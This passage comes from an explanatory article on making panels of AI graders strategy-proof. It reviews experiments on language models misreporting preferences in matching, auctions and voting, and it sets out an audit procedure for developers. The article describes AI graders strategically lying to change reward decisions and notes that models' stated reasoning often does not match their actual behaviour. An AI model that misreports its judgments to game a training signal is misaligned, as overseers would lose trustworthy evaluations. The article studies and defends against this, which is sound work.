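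Top trading cycles was an exception to the pattern. Although it is strategy-proof, Gemini misreported more under it than under EADA, while GPT-5.2 misreported less. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the more complex procedures or reasoned too much about strategy, but they can't tell which from their data.

Under the Boston procedure, applicants that misreported often got a place they preferred to the one they would have got if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, few that misreported did better and many did worse, even with preferences that made a beneficial lie possible. This comparison doesn't show that each lie helped the applicant that told it, because several applicants may have lied at once and one may have gained from another's lie. To measure how much a lie helps the liar, a test has to hold the other reports fixed.

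The models may also have been honest partly from memory. In their written reasoning, they named the procedures and their best strategies, although the prompts did not. Textbooks and papers cover deferred acceptance at length, but a model won't have read about a designer's own median rule with unusual fixed votes. The wording also mattered. GPT-5.2 was less honest in the job-market story than in the other two, although the underlying game was the same.

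The paper's example prompt for deferred acceptance also contains EADA's extra steps, which leaves some doubt about the comparison between the two procedures. This may be a mistake in the appendix, since the two gave clearly different results.

### One auction and two models

An auction experiment from August 2026 shows how much the results can depend on the model. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), three language-model bidders competed for one item, worth 40, 65 and 90 to them respectively. The auction used the VCG payment rule, under which the winner of a single item pays the second-highest bid.

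In 30 trials with each of two models, the bidder with the highest value always won. With Llama 4 Scout, that bidder bid 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Checking only who won would not have revealed this difference.

The inaccurate bids didn't reduce Llama 3.1 8B's payoff. If the next bidder bids 65, every bid above 65 wins the item at the same price. But if the highest rival bid were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, bidding 75 for an item worth 90 would reduce the bidder's payoff by about 1.1 points on average, because the bidder would miss some profitable purchases. A test with one fixed set of rivals can't show whether a model would correct its bids once errors reduced its payoff.

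Llama 4 Scout bid honestly in all 30 trials, but this is also limited evidence that it reports honestly. Even if the trials were independent, a model that misreports up to about 10% of the time could plausibly produce the same result, and these trials seem to have repeated a single set of values. The figures come from a second run, after the researchers found that their software had extracted the wrong number from some of the model's answers.

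### Rules whose honesty is easy to see

Guo proposed replacing VCG with obvious strategy-proofness, which the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017 to explain why people misreport under some strategy-proof rules and not others. Under an obviously strategy-proof rule, at every decision, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing from honesty, so a participant can see that honesty is safe without working through what the others might do.

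A second-price sealed-bid auction lacks this property. If the item is worth 30 to a bidder, it may lose with a bid of 30 and gain nothing, or win with a bid of 40 at a price of 0 and gain 30. To see that 30 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare both bids against the same rival bids. In an ascending auction, the price rises and each bidder only decides whether to stay. At a price of 20, leaving yields nothing for certain, and staying until the price reaches 30 can't do worse. Above 30, staying can only lead to a loss.

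*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared the two formats using three bidders with values from $0 to $49. It used four older models because they still made enough mistakes to study. The figures show the average bid minus the bidder's true value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
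| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In the sealed auction, the models most often planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit. That makes sense only if winners pay their own bids, so the models were applying a strategy from a different type of auction.

The evidence from matching is less clear. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the four models put between 1% and 8% of pairs in the wrong order. In an obviously strategy-proof version, they answered one question at a time, such as whether a given school was their favourite among those left. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 answers, and Claude made 16 in 194. The error measures differ between the two versions, so Zhu and colleagues can't say whether errors fell. But Claude's errors show that a model can misreport even when honesty is obviously safe.

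Changing the prompt sometimes reduced errors. Adding a short explanation that a rejection only passes the application to the next choice cut errors in complete rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. In the sealed auction, explaining that a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what it pays cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95, though this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for all 20 prompts tested. Asking models to think about their opponents raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

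The models' explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. The helpful auction prompt improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. When another prompt told models to consider the worst case, the share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. An audit should therefore score what a grader reports rather than how well it explains the rule.

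Few of the panel rules covered so far are obviously strategy-proof. In a majority vote of three, y may win even if a grader votes for x, and x may win even if it votes for y. The median rule has the same problem when graders report at the same time. A rule that passes a response only if every grader approves is obviously strategy-proof, because a grader that prefers a pass can't get one by objecting, and a grader that prefers a fail can guarantee one by objecting. Random dictatorship also qualifies if the developer draws the grader first and then asks only that grader for its favourite, which costs less than asking everyone.

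A rule may work well even if honesty is not obviously safe in Li's sense. In the matching experiment, random serial dictatorship lacked this property because applicants submitted whole rankings before learning their place in the order. Almost every ranking was still honest, and the rule's simple steps may have been enough to produce that result. Zhu and colleagues also note that more capable models already bid close to their true values, which leaves less for a simpler format to improve.

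### Checking every possible lie

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) specifies a test that measures exactly what a model would gain by lying. The prompt gives the model a true ranking, the other voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program then tries every ballot the model could submit and records which ones lead to a result the model prefers.

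In one of their examples, a three-way plurality tie like the one described earlier is broken in favour of the model's least favourite outcome. No vote can make the model's favourite win, so its best lie is to vote for its second choice.

The planned test has 600 elections with five voters and three to five outcomes, under plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. In exactly half of them, the model can get a better result by lying, so the test can distinguish a model that finds useful lies from one that lies even when lying wouldn't help. Four prompts ask the model to vote honestly, get the best result it can, remember that honesty matters, or act as an expert in voting theory. These prompts help distinguish a model that can't find a useful lie from one that finds it but won't use it.

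Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report baselines but no language model results. A program that submits random ballots finds a profitable lie in 22% of the elections where one exists, so a language model that does the same may be guessing. In elections where no profitable lie exists, the random program still submits a dishonest ballot 93% of the time.

The running example has a similar baseline. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, B can submit 1,331 score sheets for x, y and z. If A and C report honestly, 308 of these make y win under the mean, so B would succeed 23% of the time by scoring at random.

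One of the benchmark's measures counts every dishonest ballot as attempted manipulation, even one that can't affect the result. Under plurality, for example, only first choices count, so swapping second and third place never changes the outcome. Before using this measure in an audit, a developer should refine it to record these harmless changes separately from misreports that leave the grader worse off or change the decision.

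### What training can teach

A grader that can't find a lie when a developer first tests it may learn to find one later. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods. The networks came in 26 sizes, and each received one of six kinds of information about an election with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

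The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count relatively easily. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the outcome with the fewest first choices, was much harder for them to manipulate, even though a voter with full information often can. This gives some support for choosing rules that are hard to manipulate, though these networks were not language models and had limited information. The Borda count result is more worrying for graders, because ordinary reward modelling on comparisons amounts to that rule.

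### An audit procedure

A developer can combine these methods into one audit:

1. **Fix the preferences.** Tell the grader what each outcome is worth to it, so that the honest report is known. Give each model every role in turn. Zhou and colleagues rotate three models through specialist roles in this way and keep the evidence and beliefs fixed, so that only the reward differs between conditions.
2. **Compute the largest gain.** Hold the other reports fixed, try every report the grader could make, and record the best result it could get. For copies of one model, try their joint reports as well. Two copies that each rank five outcomes have 14,400 joint reports, which is still easy to check.
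3. **Add a manipulable rule for comparison.** Run the same cases under the mean score or the Borda count, and include cases where no lie pays.
4. **Vary what the grader knows.** Give it the others' exact reports, then only a summary of how they usually report, then nothing.
5. **Train on the rule and repeat.** Reward a copy of the grader for getting outcomes it values, then test it on new cases.
6. **Leave the assumed domain.** Assign preferences that the rule was not designed for, such as a ranking with a valley under the median rule.

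The fourth step should make no difference under a strategy-proof rule. If a grader misreports more when it sees the other reports, it has probably misunderstood the rule. Under the manipulable rule, the same increase suggests that the grader is using the other reports to decide how to misreport.

The other graders' reports need to vary widely during training. In the auction, any bid above 65 earned the same reward against those rivals, so training against them alone would not have taught a model to bid 90. A grader trained on a panel where its report rarely matters could likewise become less honest without losing any reward.

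Assigning preferences to a grader shows how it handles a rule, but not what preferences it already has. If training has already shaped the grader, the developer can compare its reports when they affect the decision with its reports when they don't. Both prompts should describe the same consequences. Otherwise, the leniency that Gupta and colleagues found could be mistaken for strategic reporting.

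### Reading the results

| Under the strategy-proof rule | Under the manipulable rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Lies that pay | The grader responds to incentives, and the rule removes them |
| Honest | Honest | The grader can't find the lies or doesn't use them |
| Lies that don't pay | Lies that pay | The grader is strategic but misunderstands the strategy-proof rule |
| Lies that don't pay | Lies that don't pay | The grader is confused or answers inconsistently |
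| Lies that pay | Any result | The preferences fall outside the domain, or the software doesn't implement the rule correctly |

The first pattern is the best evidence that the rule itself is working. The contrast between random serial dictatorship and the Boston procedure comes close to that pattern. Gemini's results under top trading cycles look more like the third pattern, and the natural remedy there is a clearer description or a simpler rule.

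If a grader reports honestly under both the strategy-proof rule and the manipulable one, the result doesn't show that the strategy-proof rule works, because that rule hasn't been tested on a grader that was trying to beat it. The developer should repeat the manipulable cases and instruct the grader to get the best possible outcome. If the grader now finds lies that improve the outcome, it was already able to find them, and its honesty depends on its instructions or habits. If it still finds none, later training may still teach it to.

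If a grader can gain from lying under a supposedly strategy-proof rule, one of the proof's assumptions has failed. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose a grader's ranking has a valley on 2% of prompts, the other reports make lying beneficial to the grader in two out of nine of those cases, and the grader lies in 90% of the cases where it would benefit. Its lies would then change the decision on about 0.4% of prompts, or 1,200 times in a training run with 300,000 prompts. The audit measures the 90%, but the 2% has to be estimated by sampling the graders' real rankings, and an error of one percentage point in that estimate would change the total by 600.
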